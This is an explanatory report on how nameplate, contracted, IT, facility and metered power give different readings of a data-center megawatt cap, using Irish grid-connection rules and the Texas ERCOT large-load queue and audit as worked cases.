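# Nameplate, contracted, IT and metered power as definitions for a data-center power cap

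## What a megawatt can mean at a data center

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Owners, utilities and journalists usually give its size in megawatts (MW, millions of watts). But "100 MW" can mean the rating of the installed equipment, the capacity that a grid company has reserved, the power available to the computers alone, or the power that the site actually draws. For a single site, the largest of these can be several times the smallest, so a law that sets a limit in megawatts without defining them leaves it unclear which sites it covers.

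Some of the interest in power limits comes from worries about electricity prices and strained grids, and some comes from people who want to limit AI computing and need a quantity that outsiders can measure. Outsiders can't count a chip's operations, but they can see the substation and cooling machinery that a large computing site needs. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calls power the most important metric to watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that chips that draw no power are of no use to anyone trying to break an agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. It estimates that computing equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common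 yardstick, draws about 10 MW, which is also roughly the size above which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. Power is still only a rough proxy for AI computing, because a steady 10 MW load could equally belong to a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine.

A fixed limit also allows more computing over time, whichever definition of a megawatt it uses. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the computation per watt of leading chips doubles about every two years, and Epoch AI's regularly updated page *AI energy use* still gives the 40% rate. At that pace, 100 MW of new chips in five years would do more than five times the work of 100 MW of new chips today. Since 2024, the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity, by Epoch AI's count, has doubled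 every seven. The ratio of computing to power in these records has therefore grown about 40% a year, consistent with the chip trend. A lawmaker who wants to hold computing constant would have to lower the cap on a schedule.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity from the grid enters a data center at the point of interconnection, where the grid company's line meets the site's own substation. The utility's meter is normally here, and the connection agreement caps the flow at this point. Transformers then step the voltage down, and cables carry the power around the campus. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss at each stage of the whole route, starting with 2 to 3% in medium- and low-voltage distribution.

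Some data centers use behind-the-meter generation, which is power produced for a site without passing through the utility's meter. Grid connections have become a bottleneck, and *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes companies turning to their own generators, typically gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one example. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the plan was to start with on-site gas and add grid supply as the campus grew. A meter at the grid interconnection doesn't measure the turbines' output, even though that output powers the same computers.

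The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) comes next. Its batteries and converters carry the load between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators. In an "online" UPS, all the power passes through the converters all the time, and 2 to 4% of it is lost. The generators, usually diesel, stand idle for most of the year. The plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for Anthropic, include 238 generators.

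The pumps, compressors and fans that cool a data center draw power on a separate branch from the computers. In a modern AI data center, liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and carries their heat to a water loop. Chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release the heat into the air.

The remaining power reaches the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, where IT power is measured. The rack's power supply then loses 4 to 6%, and the voltage regulators on the circuit boards, which lower the voltage to the fraction of a volt that a chip needs, lose another 8 to 12%. Of every 100 watts that enter the rack to power a chip, about 83 to 88 reach it. The losses still count as IT power because they occur after the point of measurement, so even the narrowest of the usual definitions covers a good deal besides computation.

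### Five readings

**Nameplate power** is the largest load the installed equipment is rated to carry, whether or not it ever does. An inspector can read it from plates and data sheets without turning anything on. A chip's rating is its thermal design power, which Epoch AI treats as a maximum because actual consumption varies with the workload.

A nameplate figure needs a note on whether it includes spare equipment. Suppose a hall needs 10 MW and its owner installs six UPS units of 2 MW each, so that the hall can keep running if one fails. The nameplate power is 12 MW with the spare and 10 MW without it. An owner who installs two complete power paths, each able to carry the whole hall, has 20 MW of equipment serving the same 10 MW load. According to Epoch AI's published methodology, the total capacity of backup generators often matches the site's peak demand but sometimes falls well short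 of it, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. Adding up the generators' nameplate ratings can therefore overestimate or underestimate the site's demand.

**Contracted capacity** is the most power that a site may draw from the grid under its connection agreement. It can be set years before the first rack arrives. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that operators usually contract for the facility's maximum theoretical demand and must build for it, even if part of the capacity sits idle in normal operation. Contracted capacity will therefore usually exceed actual power use at a site that gets all its power from the grid, but it may be far below actual use at a site with its own turbines.

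**IT power** is the power available to servers, storage and networking, excluding cooling and electrical losses. It is also called "critical IT load" in the industry. **Facility power** is IT power plus cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site. The choice between them can change which data center ranks as the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses IT power, and in November it ranked Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle site first at about 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW. To estimate facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google) and by 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. If those defaults hold for both sites, New Carlisle needs about 1,244 MW and Colossus 2 needs about 1,324 MW, which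 puts Colossus 2 first. All four numbers are estimates with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI has also used facility power as its headline figure, when it introduced its public database of large sites.

**Metered power** is the power a site actually draws, and a figure for it means little without the period over which it was measured. When thousands of chips train one AI model, they work in step and pause together to exchange results or save their progress. Mughees and colleagues report that these pauses can take a facility from nearly full load down towards an idle level of 20 to 25% within seconds, and back up just as quickly. A meter that logs every second records these drops, but they almost disappear in an hourly average, which makes the training run look like a large, fairly steady load to a grid planner. For the same number of megawatts, a cap on the highest second is therefore stricter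 than a cap on the highest hour, which is stricter than a cap on the yearly average.

### Megawatts and megavolt-amperes

Transformer plates and many grid documents give capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts but not the same. When alternating current falls out of step with the voltage, some of the power, called reactive power, moves back and forth between the grid and the site without doing net work. Cables and transformers still have to carry the associated current, so their ratings must allow for it. With real power P in megawatts and reactive power Q in megavars, the apparent power in MVA is the square root of P² + Q². The ratio of real to apparent power is the power factor.

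A 100 MVA connection delivers 95 MW at a power factor of 0.95, along with about 31 megavars of reactive power. At 0.99 it delivers 99 MW. The difference between MVA and MW should be small for the computers. *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers* (2026) assigns them a fixed power factor close to 1 because they draw power through the UPS rectifier. Motors in pumps and chillers tend to have lower power factors. A 100 MVA limit is therefore never looser than a 100 MW limit and is usually a little tighter, but the difference matters only to sites operating close to the limit.

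### Ratios that connect the readings

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the industry's best-known ratio, is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same period. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. At 1.1, overhead is 9.1% of total energy use, and at 1.2 it is 16.7% (1 − 1/PUE). The result depends on where the operator meters the IT equipment, which gives operators some room to manipulate it.

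PUE measures a site's efficiency and doesn't indicate its size, since a 5 MW site and a 500 MW site can both report 1.2. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) notes that a facility with a low PUE may still force a utility to reinforce its network, and recommends pairing energy metrics with the site's maximum and minimum demand and its reactive power. It also calls any universal breakdown of a data center's load misleading, and the same caution applies to every multiplier in this field.

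Epoch AI uses the term peak PUE for a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Ordinary PUE is averaged over a year, including cool nights and times when servers are only partly busy. Peak PUE reflects the power a site must be able to supply on a hot afternoon with everything running, so Epoch AI expects it to be slightly higher. Google averaged a PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google's sites. Its default of 1.4 for other companies is less well supported. That default is the average of two published figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute for data centers above 30 MW and 1.35 from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for typical rented space. The Uptime figure, at least, is an average of ordinary PUEs, so by Epoch AI's own reasoning the true peak value could be somewhat above 1.4.

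To get from capacity to consumption takes another ratio. Load factor is average draw divided by peak draw. Some sources divide by a capacity instead, and the results are not interchangeable. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) divides average annual draw by the facility's nameplate power and then computes yearly energy as

energy (MWh) = nameplate power (MW) × 8,760 hours × coefficient.

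In an earlier bottom-up calibration, the coefficient for conventional servers is about 0.48 if the designers sized the building for the servers' rated maximum and about 0.58 if they sized it for a measured maximum. For AI training, it is 0.62 to 0.75. A 100 MW facility would therefore average between 48 and 75 MW over a year, depending on what it houses and how conservatively its designers sized it. A power cap has to specify which definition of power it uses to determine whether such a facility counts as a 100 MW site.

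### One site or all of them

A limit can also apply at two scales. A **site threshold** applies a rule to any single facility above a given size. An **aggregate ceiling** limits the total power of all facilities in a country, a region or a company. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts (30,000 MW) of facility power if every chip were at full use. It calculated this figure rather than metering it, multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold and then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the facility's power use. Spread evenly, that total would fit into 300 sites of 100 MW each. A threshold covering only sites above 100 MW would apply to none of them, but a national ceiling could still limit their total power however the owners divided it among sites.

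How much this matters for AI depends on whether small sites can work together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that progress in distributed training, which splits one training run across several locations, will make even small clusters useful when combined.

Every site threshold needs an **aggregation rule**, the test that decides when several buildings, meters or owners count as one facility. Three neighboring 40 MW buildings could count as one 120 MW site or as three sites far below the limit. The physical equipment doesn't determine which count is right, because the buildings may share a fence and a substation but have separate meters and tenants. An aggregate ceiling across sites avoids most of this problem, but someone then has to find and add up all the small sites, and smaller sites are harder to find.

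### The same 50,000 chips, measured several ways

If a site has 50,000 accelerators (the specialized chips that do most AI computing), each rated at 1 kilowatt, the chips alone have a combined rating of 50 MW.

They sit in servers that also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking. From the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized system with 72 AI chips, Epoch AI calculates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its accelerators. Switches between servers, management machines and other IT equipment add a further factor of 1.14. Together that is 1.74, and the site needs

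50,000 × 1 kW × 1.74 = 87 MW of IT power.

Facility power is about 104 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2 and about 122 MW at 1.4, where the chips account for 41% of the total.

This site is therefore 13 MW below a 100 MW limit on IT power, but it exceeds the same limit on facility power at either value of peak PUE. It would also exceed a 100 MW limit on contracted capacity if the operator takes all its power from the grid and, as is usual, contracts for the maximum. An operator with 25 MW of gas turbines on site could contract for less than 100 MW even at the higher PUE. The table adds the other definitions, and its last column gives the number of such chips that a 100 MW limit would allow.

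| What the limit counts | Power of the 50,000-chip site | Chips that fit under 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips alone | 50 MW | 100,000 |
| IT power | 87 MW | about 57,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | 104 MW | about 48,000 |
| Facility power, peak PUE 1.4 | 122 MW | about 41,000 |
| Metered power, yearly average at 62–75% of facility power | 65–91 MW | about 55,000–77,000 |
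| Nameplate power of two full power paths, spare included | 209–244 MW | about 20,000–24,000 |

The permitted number of chips falls by a factor of four or more from the top row to the bottom, even though the hardware and the number written into the law stay the same.

Confusing average PUE with peak PUE can change whether this site falls under the cap. A regulator who multiplies the site's 87 MW of IT power by Google's yearly average PUE of 1.09 gets 95 MW, which is under the cap. Using Epoch AI's peak PUE for Google instead gives 104 MW, which is over it. The first figure estimates what the site would draw at full computing load in average weather, and the second estimates what it must be able to draw on its worst day. Either could be a sensible quantity to regulate.

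The definition also affects how an operator over the limit can comply. If the rule counts facility power and the peak PUE is 1.2, the operator can bring the site under 100 MW by removing about 2,100 of the 50,000 chips. The operator can also keep all 50,000 by improving the cooling enough to lower the peak PUE to 1.15 or less. Under a rule that counts IT power, better cooling does not make room for any more servers.

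## Ireland: rules tied to contracted grid capacity

Data centers used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% ten years earlier, according to the Central Statistics Office. A moratorium had kept most new data centers around Dublin from connecting to the grid for several years. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), replaced the moratorium with conditions that any new data center must meet to connect. The conditions are stricter for larger data centers, and the CRU measures size by contracted capacity.

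### Maximum import capacity

In Ireland, contracted capacity is called maximum import capacity (MIC) and is measured in megavolt-amperes. A customer requests a MIC when it applies for a connection, and the agreed value goes into the connection agreement. EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission grid, sets out the rules in its *MIC Administration Policy for Customers Connected to the Transmission System* (2020). It plans grid reinforcements to deliver each customer's full MIC. It also bases part of the customer's charges on the MIC, so a customer that reserves more than it needs pays for the unused capacity. The connection doesn't physically limit a customer's draw to its MIC. A customer that exceeds its MIC pays a penalty, and EirGrid can order it to cut demand, or disconnect it, if the security of the system requires that.

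### Three tiers, two duties

Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a law firm's summary of the new rules, divides data centers by MIC:

| MIC | Generation or storage | Renewable supply |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 MVA | No duty | No duty |
| 1 MVA to under 10 MVA | On-site generation to match the full MIC, behind the meter | 80% of annual demand |
| 10 MVA or more | Generation or storage to match the full MIC, on site or electrically close, with its own connection and meter | 80% of annual demand |

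Even below 1 MVA, the grid companies consider whether the local network has room. The load that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000 H100 chips is close to the 10 MVA threshold, and a cluster of that size would only just reach the top tier. The thresholds apply to the whole data center, and EirGrid forbids developers to split a project to get into a lower tier.

The generation duty depends on contracted power, while the renewable duty depends on metered energy. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) gives a worked example of both for a 30 MVA site, treating 1 MVA as 1 MW. EirGrid multiplies a generator's nameplate power by a de-rating factor, which reflects how much of the output the grid can rely on when supply is tight. The factor is 0.863 for gas turbines, so a site that relied on gas alone would need 30 ÷ 0.863 = 34.8 MW of turbines.

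For the renewable duty, EirGrid assumes that the site draws 80% of its MIC on average:

30 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 210,240 MWh a year, of which 80% is about 168,000 MWh.

A wind farm that averages 35% of its rating would need 54.9 MW of turbines to produce that much. The wind farm also counts towards the generation duty, but its de-rating factor of 0.056 reduces its contribution to 3.1 MW. Gas turbines have to cover the remaining 26.9 MW, which requires 31.2 MW of gas capacity.

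If the servers are less busy and the site averages 50% of its MIC, the same method reduces the renewable duty to about 105,000 MWh a year and the wind farm to 34 MW. The gas requirement rises slightly, to 32.5 MW, because there is less wind capacity to offset it.

EirGrid's assumptions about data-center load vary. Its *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026), published on the same day, assumes that a 100 MW data center runs at full load all year and consumes 876,000 MWh. Four 100 MW solar farms, each averaging 20% of its rating and losing 7% of its output to grid limits, would cover 74% of that, which isn't enough. If EirGrid had assumed an 80% load here too, they would cover 93% and pass easily. The assumption matters because EirGrid ends an application if it predicts a shortfall.

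Once the site is running, EirGrid uses metered data to check compliance. The operator has six years to build up its renewable supply, and from the seventh year EirGrid compares actual demand with actual renewable output every year. If renewable output is less than 80% of demand, EirGrid may reduce the site's contracted capacity (MIC) to the level that the renewable supply supports, or terminate the agreement.

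The position of the generator also changes what the MIC measures. In the top tier, the generator has its own connection and sells into the wholesale market. Its electricity reaches the data center through the data center's own connection, so the MIC limits all the power the site uses except what its backup generators supply. In the middle tier, the generator sits behind the meter, so a 9 MVA connection and 9 MW of on-site generation could in principle supply an 18 MW load, with a contracted capacity of only 9 MVA. A data center with its own gas plant and no grid connection would have no MIC. Matheson reports that the CRU regards such "islanded" sites as contrary to national policy, but in a country that allowed them, a cap on contracted capacity would not cover them.

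A battery can satisfy the top tier's duty, but recharging it adds to demand on the local grid. EirGrid gives the example of a 100 MW data center with 300 MW of storage, which together could draw 400 MW from the local grid for a significant period, although the data center's own MIC would still be 100 MW.

A court case could change these rules. Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) reports that on April 27, 2026 the High Court allowed three environmental groups to challenge the CRU's decision. The groups say the decision would lock the country into fossil gas. EirGrid warned in May that anyone who applies while the case is pending does so at their own risk.

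### How much of the contracted capacity is in use

EirGrid's *AIRAA 2026 2035 Ireland*, a ten-year forecast of supply and demand, puts the capacity contracted to data centers and "new technology loads" at about 2,100 MVA on the transmission grid and about 300 MVA on the 110-kilovolt part of the distribution grid, for a total of 2,400 MVA. The forecast covers 22 data center projects, some of which have signed agreements but are not yet connected.

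The CSO publishes what data centers consumed. For 2025 the figure is 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Dividing by the hours in the year gives the average draw:

7,663,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 875 MW.

That is 36% of 2,400 MVA if 1 MVA counts as 1 MW, and 38% at a power factor of 0.95. The CSO also counts data centers on the distribution grid, so dividing by the transmission figure alone would wrongly give 42%.

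Converting to megawatts also corrects for the different lengths of quarters. Average power rose from 829 MW in the last quarter of 2024 to 843 MW in the first quarter of 2025, and it reached 902 MW by the end of 2025. The CSO describes a slowdown in the first quarter of 2025, when consumption fell from 1,830 to 1,821 GWh, but that quarter was two days shorter than the one before.

The 36% is imprecise because the two figures behind it cover different sets of sites. CSO searched about 2.6 million meters for data centers, using company names, business parks and unusually high consumption, according to the background notes to its *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*. The lowest threshold in the search is half a gigawatt-hour a year, an average draw of about 57 kilowatts, so the total includes fairly small sites but can miss the smallest. EirGrid's *All-Island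 Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* limits its category to sites with dedicated connections at 110 kilovolts or more, which leaves out small data centers and includes some large technology sites that aren't data centers. The Irish Times' *Power-hungry data centres fuel increasingly fractious debate about squeezed national grid* (2026) counts 121 data centers, against EirGrid's 22 projects, though one project may contain several buildings. The small sites that only CSO counts raise the 36%, while the technology sites that only EirGrid counts lower it.

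EirGrid's own demand figure mostly avoids this problem because it covers the same category of customers as the contracts. It was 959 MVA in 2024, or 40% of the contracted total.

| Quantity | Value | Share of 2,400 MVA |
|---|---|---|
| EirGrid, demand in 2024 | 959 MVA | 40% |
| CSO, average draw in 2024 | 794 MW | 33% |
| CSO, average draw in 2025 | 875 MW | 36% |
| EirGrid, low forecast for 2035 | 1,402 MVA | 58% |
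| EirGrid, median forecast for 2035 | 1,870 MVA | 78% |
| EirGrid, high forecast for 2035 | 2,183 MVA | 91% |

The two figures for 2024 probably differ partly because of the extra technology sites and partly because of timing. EirGrid models demand as rising from one December peak to the next, so its 959 MVA looks like a year-end value, while the CSO's 794 MW is an annual average. By either count, well over half of the contracted capacity was unused.

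### Why operators reserve more than they use

Much of the unused capacity belongs to sites that are still growing. A data center fills up over several years, but its owner wants to secure the full capacity before paying for the first building. Bonserio and Daly (2026), in *Potential impact of the Large Energy User Connection Policy*, assume that a new Irish site uses 10% of its capacity in its first year and 80% from the fifth year on. On that assumption, even a mature site leaves an average of a fifth of its reservation unused. The operator needs some of that margin to avoid the penalty at peak load.

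Giving capacity back is also hard to undo. EirGrid offers surrendered capacity to other customers and treats any later increase as a new application. Since December 2025, new applications have carried the generation and renewable duties, from which older contracts are exempt. Almost all of the remaining growth under existing contracts is in the greater Dublin area, and nearly all of those contracts predate the 2021 direction under which new data centers were first told to bring their own generation. By mid-2025 only one new data center had won a contract under that direction, so a company that gave up an old Dublin contract could not easily replace it.

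Capacity charges discourage excessive reservations, as EirGrid intended, but a customer starts paying them only once it is connected. Before that, it has to post a security bond, which may be small compared with the value of keeping a place on a grid with little spare capacity.

The gap between reserved and used power mostly makes a limit on a single site strict, but it does more damage to an aggregate ceiling. If Ireland capped the total MIC of its data centers at 3,000 MVA, existing contracts would already fill 2,400 MVA, leaving room for six new sites of 100 MVA, even though the country's data centers draw less than 1,000 MW on average. Companies with existing contracts could increase their draw to about two and a half times the 2024 level without requesting new capacity. The ceiling could therefore block new entrants for years without slowing the growth of computing.

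A ceiling on contracted capacity might also set off a rush to sign contracts. An industry survey for the CRU found about 5.8 GW of possible new demand on top of existing contracts, nearly as much as Ireland's record peak demand of 6.02 GW, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres may need additional electricity supply* (2025). EirGrid handles data center applications on a first-come, first-served basis, so the remaining room under a ceiling would go to whoever applied early, whether or not they were ready to build.

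### Checking the number

An inspector with access to a site's connection agreement and monthly bill can easily verify its contracted capacity by comparing the MIC in the agreement with the capacity charges on the bill. This doesn't require visiting the site or knowing anything about its servers. The grid company has reason to keep the MIC accurate because it uses the figure for planning and billing. For the largest customers, meters record consumption every 15 minutes, so an inspector can also check whether a site has stayed within its contract.

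Adding up the national total takes more work. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* (2026) explains that developers apply to EirGrid for sites of 20 MVA or more and to ESB Networks, the distribution company, for smaller ones, so a regulator would need records from both. It would also have to define a data center. The CSO notes that no agreed definition exists, and it may revise past totals when it finds meters that it missed or included by mistake. Outsiders have much less information. Bonserio and Daly complain of a lack of transparent, detailed data on Irish data centers, and a published national total doesn't show whether a particular campus is above or below 100 MW.

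### Ramp-up and unused capacity

A site's MIC can rise in stages. EirGrid's 2020 policy normally allows up to three steps over 18 months, with dates written into the connection agreement. Its *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2019) had already offered data centers a longer schedule. Under the 2026 rules, each step also depends on generation being in place. A top-tier site with a final MIC of 90 MVA but only 30 MW of de-rated generation in place may not go beyond 30 MVA. A power cap could count either the final MIC or the stage now in force. Counting only the current stage would leave more room under the cap, but several sites could reach their later stages together and exceed it.

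A customer who wants a smaller maximum import capacity (MIC) must give 18 months' notice and keep paying for the old level during that period. If it cancels partway through a ramp-up, it pays for those 18 months at the highest level on the schedule, even if it never reached that level. It can't transfer the spare capacity to a site elsewhere.

EirGrid can also reduce a MIC itself. If a data center loses its generator, the operator must apply for a MIC that its remaining generation can support, and it gets the rest back only when a replacement is running. If a generator breaks down more often than others of its type, its de-rated value may be reduced, and the data center's MIC may fall with it. But the 2026 policy does not list low use as a ground for reduction, and the 2020 policy leaves it to the customer to request a lower MIC. A government that wanted to cap total contracted capacity would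 have to add an expiry date for unused reservations.

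## Texas and Ohio: requested, approved and used power

On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers waiting to connect to the state's main grid and told officials to hold them all until it was finished. Developers had requested about 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of that was for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Requested power in Texas is about 80 times the combined record peaks of the large sites in operation, while contracted capacity in Ireland is two to three times what data centers draw.

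### Four figures for one grid

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. It keeps a queue of "large loads", which ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) defines as customers with a peak demand of 75 MW or more at a single site. The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* (2025). By April 2026 it had reached 445.8 GW, and Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown:

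| Stage in April 2026 | Power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted to ERCOT | 321 GW | 72% |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 GW | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 GW | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 GW | 1.3% |

The last row counts each operating project at its highest recorded draw. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) adds up these peaks even though they happened at different times. A site approved for 300 MW whose draw has peaked at 120 MW adds 120 MW to the row. The rows above it instead count megawatts that developers want or that ERCOT has approved.

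The queue doesn't show how much capacity companies have built. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by ERCOT and the consultancy DNV, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues put it at 10.2 GW in 2025, including cryptocurrency mines. They count the potential demand of each site's IT equipment, power distribution and cooling, which is close to nameplate power for the whole facility. They estimate that the same sites drew about 2.8 GW on summer weekday afternoons, when the grid is busiest, and used 25,177 GWh over the whole year, an average of 2.9 GW.

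Suppose Texas had capped the total power of its data centers at 10 GW. Requested power would be more than 40 times the cap. Approved power would be about three times the cap, since the bottom three rows of the table add up to 31 GW, though not all of that is for data centers. Installed capacity would be just above the cap, and actual draw could more than triple before reaching it.

### Why the requests are so large

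Requesting a grid connection costs little compared with building a data center, and an early place in the queue can be worth a lot. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus might ask for 500 MW at each of three locations and build wherever the power comes first. The queue then holds 1,500 MW for a 500 MW project. Other developers apply before they have land, financing or a customer. ERCOT has said that its own demand forecasts are wrong because so many data centers request connections prematurely (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*).

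Rosenberg and colleagues investigated 40 of the 244 data center requests in a log from Texas utilities and concluded that those 40 included most of the log's viable projects. If they are right, fewer than 80 of the requests were viable, which is less than a third. The viable share could be higher in megawatts, because the 40 requests made up a large part of the planned capacity.

Texas had already tried to discourage weak requests with Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025. The bill required the state's Public Utility Commission to set a threshold of 75 MW unless it found a lower one necessary (S&P Global, 2025). Customers above the threshold must tell ERCOT about their backup generators and may have to cut their demand in a grid emergency, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The commission's draft rules would add a deposit of $50,000 per MW (ERCOT, 2026), or $5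 million for a 100 MW site and nearly $24 billion for the full 474 GW.

The 75 MW threshold refers to peak demand, but an unbuilt site has no metered peak, so ERCOT has to use the peak that the developer requests. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by requesting 74 MW, and one who requests 100 MW is above it even if the site will never draw more than 50 MW.

ERCOT used to study requests one by one, but in June 2026 regulators approved a process called Batch Zero for studying projects of 75 MW or more together. ERCOT (2026) describes three classes. "Base load" projects are mature and fully studied, and they receive all the power they asked for. For "studied load", ERCOT works out how much of the request the grid can serve. "Excluded load" has to wait for a later batch.

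ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify as base or studied load. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state legislators by ERCOT's chief executive, lists about 205 GW as eligible on July 28. Of this, 65 GW was eligible as base load and 114 GW as studied load, and ERCOT had not yet classified the other 25 GW. Another 274 GW was ineligible because it had no qualifying study, and 20 GW because it had a study but no computer model of how the site would behave on the grid. The new process had therefore removed more than half of the requested power before the governor ordered his audit, but the eligible power was still about twice what ERCOT had expected.

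### The audit and the pause

ERCOT (2026) set out its response to the governor's order on August 20. It stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more permission to switch on. Seventeen such projects had finished every other step and were due to start by the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years, more than the record peaks of all the large sites already operating.

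The pause doesn't apply to sites between 25 and 75 MW. An ERCOT list from April had 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines in that range, totaling 8,766 MW, or an average of 56 MW each. The threshold was meant to catch the largest sites, but the sites in this group were together larger than the 17 finished projects it held back. The American Public Power Association (2026) notes that sites with no grid connection also generally fall outside ERCOT's process.

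The audit covers about 250 to 300 projects with 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). For many claims, such as having ordered equipment or hired a builder, developers had provided only signed declarations. ERCOT can now ask for the purchase orders, delivery schedules and contracts. It plans to inspect some sites due to switch on before April 2027. Developers must also disclose any substantially similar requests, which should expose some duplicates. A project that fails verification or doesn't respond loses its place in Batch Zero.

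As of early December 2026, the audit has no published findings. ERCOT plans to file its reports on December 10, and the commission meets on December 17. In September ERCOT sent utilities a provisional class for each project. It warns in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) that a project may still be disqualified if it doesn't meet its conditions. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still lists verification as a step before the final classes. Rains (2026) reported in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state environmental regulators had resumed work on data center permits by mid-November, but those permits are separate from permission to use the grid.

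Early results suggest that even the more advanced projects have work to do. By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the computer models that developers must submit and found only about 18% acceptable on first review. A project with a deficient model may still be real, and its developer has 24 days to fix the model.

The information that the governor asked ERCOT to collect may be the most useful part of the exercise for a power cap. It includes each project's projected annual and peak consumption, any on-site generation, and who owns and controls the project. A regulator could use the consumption and generation figures to estimate metered power from a request, and the ownership information to find sites that share an owner. But the consumption figures are developers' own projections. Purchase orders can show that a developer is serious, but not how much power the finished site will use.

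### What 54 data centers drew

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues is the best evidence on that last point. ERCOT gave the team power readings from 54 data centers, taken at regular intervals from the start of each site's service until August 31, 2025. The records covered between one and almost six years. For each site, the team divided each day's highest draw by the capacity the site was approved to take from the grid, and averaged the results across sites.

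Daily peak draw averaged about 20% of approved capacity in the first 1,000 days of operation, then rose gradually to about 30% by 2,000 days. Average draw must have been lower than these daily peaks. The highest draw that each site had reached so far climbed for the first one to two years, then leveled off at between 40% and 50% of approved capacity.

A site approved for 100 MW would therefore typically have a daily peak of 20 MW in the early years and 30 MW later, with a record peak of 40 to 50 MW. Such a site would exceed a 50 MW limit on approved capacity but not one on metered power, even if the limit applied to its highest reading ever.

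Part of the explanation is that sites take time to start. The team measured the time from a site's first draw of power to the start of real operations, judging the starting point by eye from the readings:

| Type of site | Number in sample | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing, large companies | 28 | 88 days | 289 days |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 13 | 42 days | 141 days |
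| Colocation (space rented to other companies) | 7 | 0 days | 19 days |
| AI, large companies | 6 | 0 days | 248 days |

The mean for AI sites is misleading because the paper's percentiles imply that four of the six started almost immediately and the other two took about two years. But slow starts can't explain the low percentages, because the team counted days only from the start of operations.

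The paper gives the ratio of peak draw to approved capacity only as an average for the whole group, although the team calculated it separately for each type of site. It also gives each type's share of the sum of all sites' yearly peaks. Cryptocurrency mines made up 51% of that total in 2025 and are forecast to fall to 23% by 2035. Over the same period, the forecast share for sites run by large technology companies, including their AI sites, rises from 10% to 37%, while colocation stays between 40% and 45%.

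This mix affects the estimate of total draw. The estimated average over the year is slightly higher than the draw on summer afternoons, which is unusual for a group of electricity customers. This is probably because cryptocurrency mines shut down when power is most expensive. An AI company with costly chips has much less reason to shut down.

The total of 2.8 GW may also be too low, because the team measured draw as a share of approved capacity but then multiplied that share by installed capacity. Suppose a site has approval for 100 MW, has built 60 MW and draws 45 MW. It draws 45% of its approved capacity, and 45% of the installed 60 MW is only 27 MW, not the 45 MW it actually draws. The error disappears only if sites have installed all their approved capacity.

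### How far the sample speaks for AI campuses

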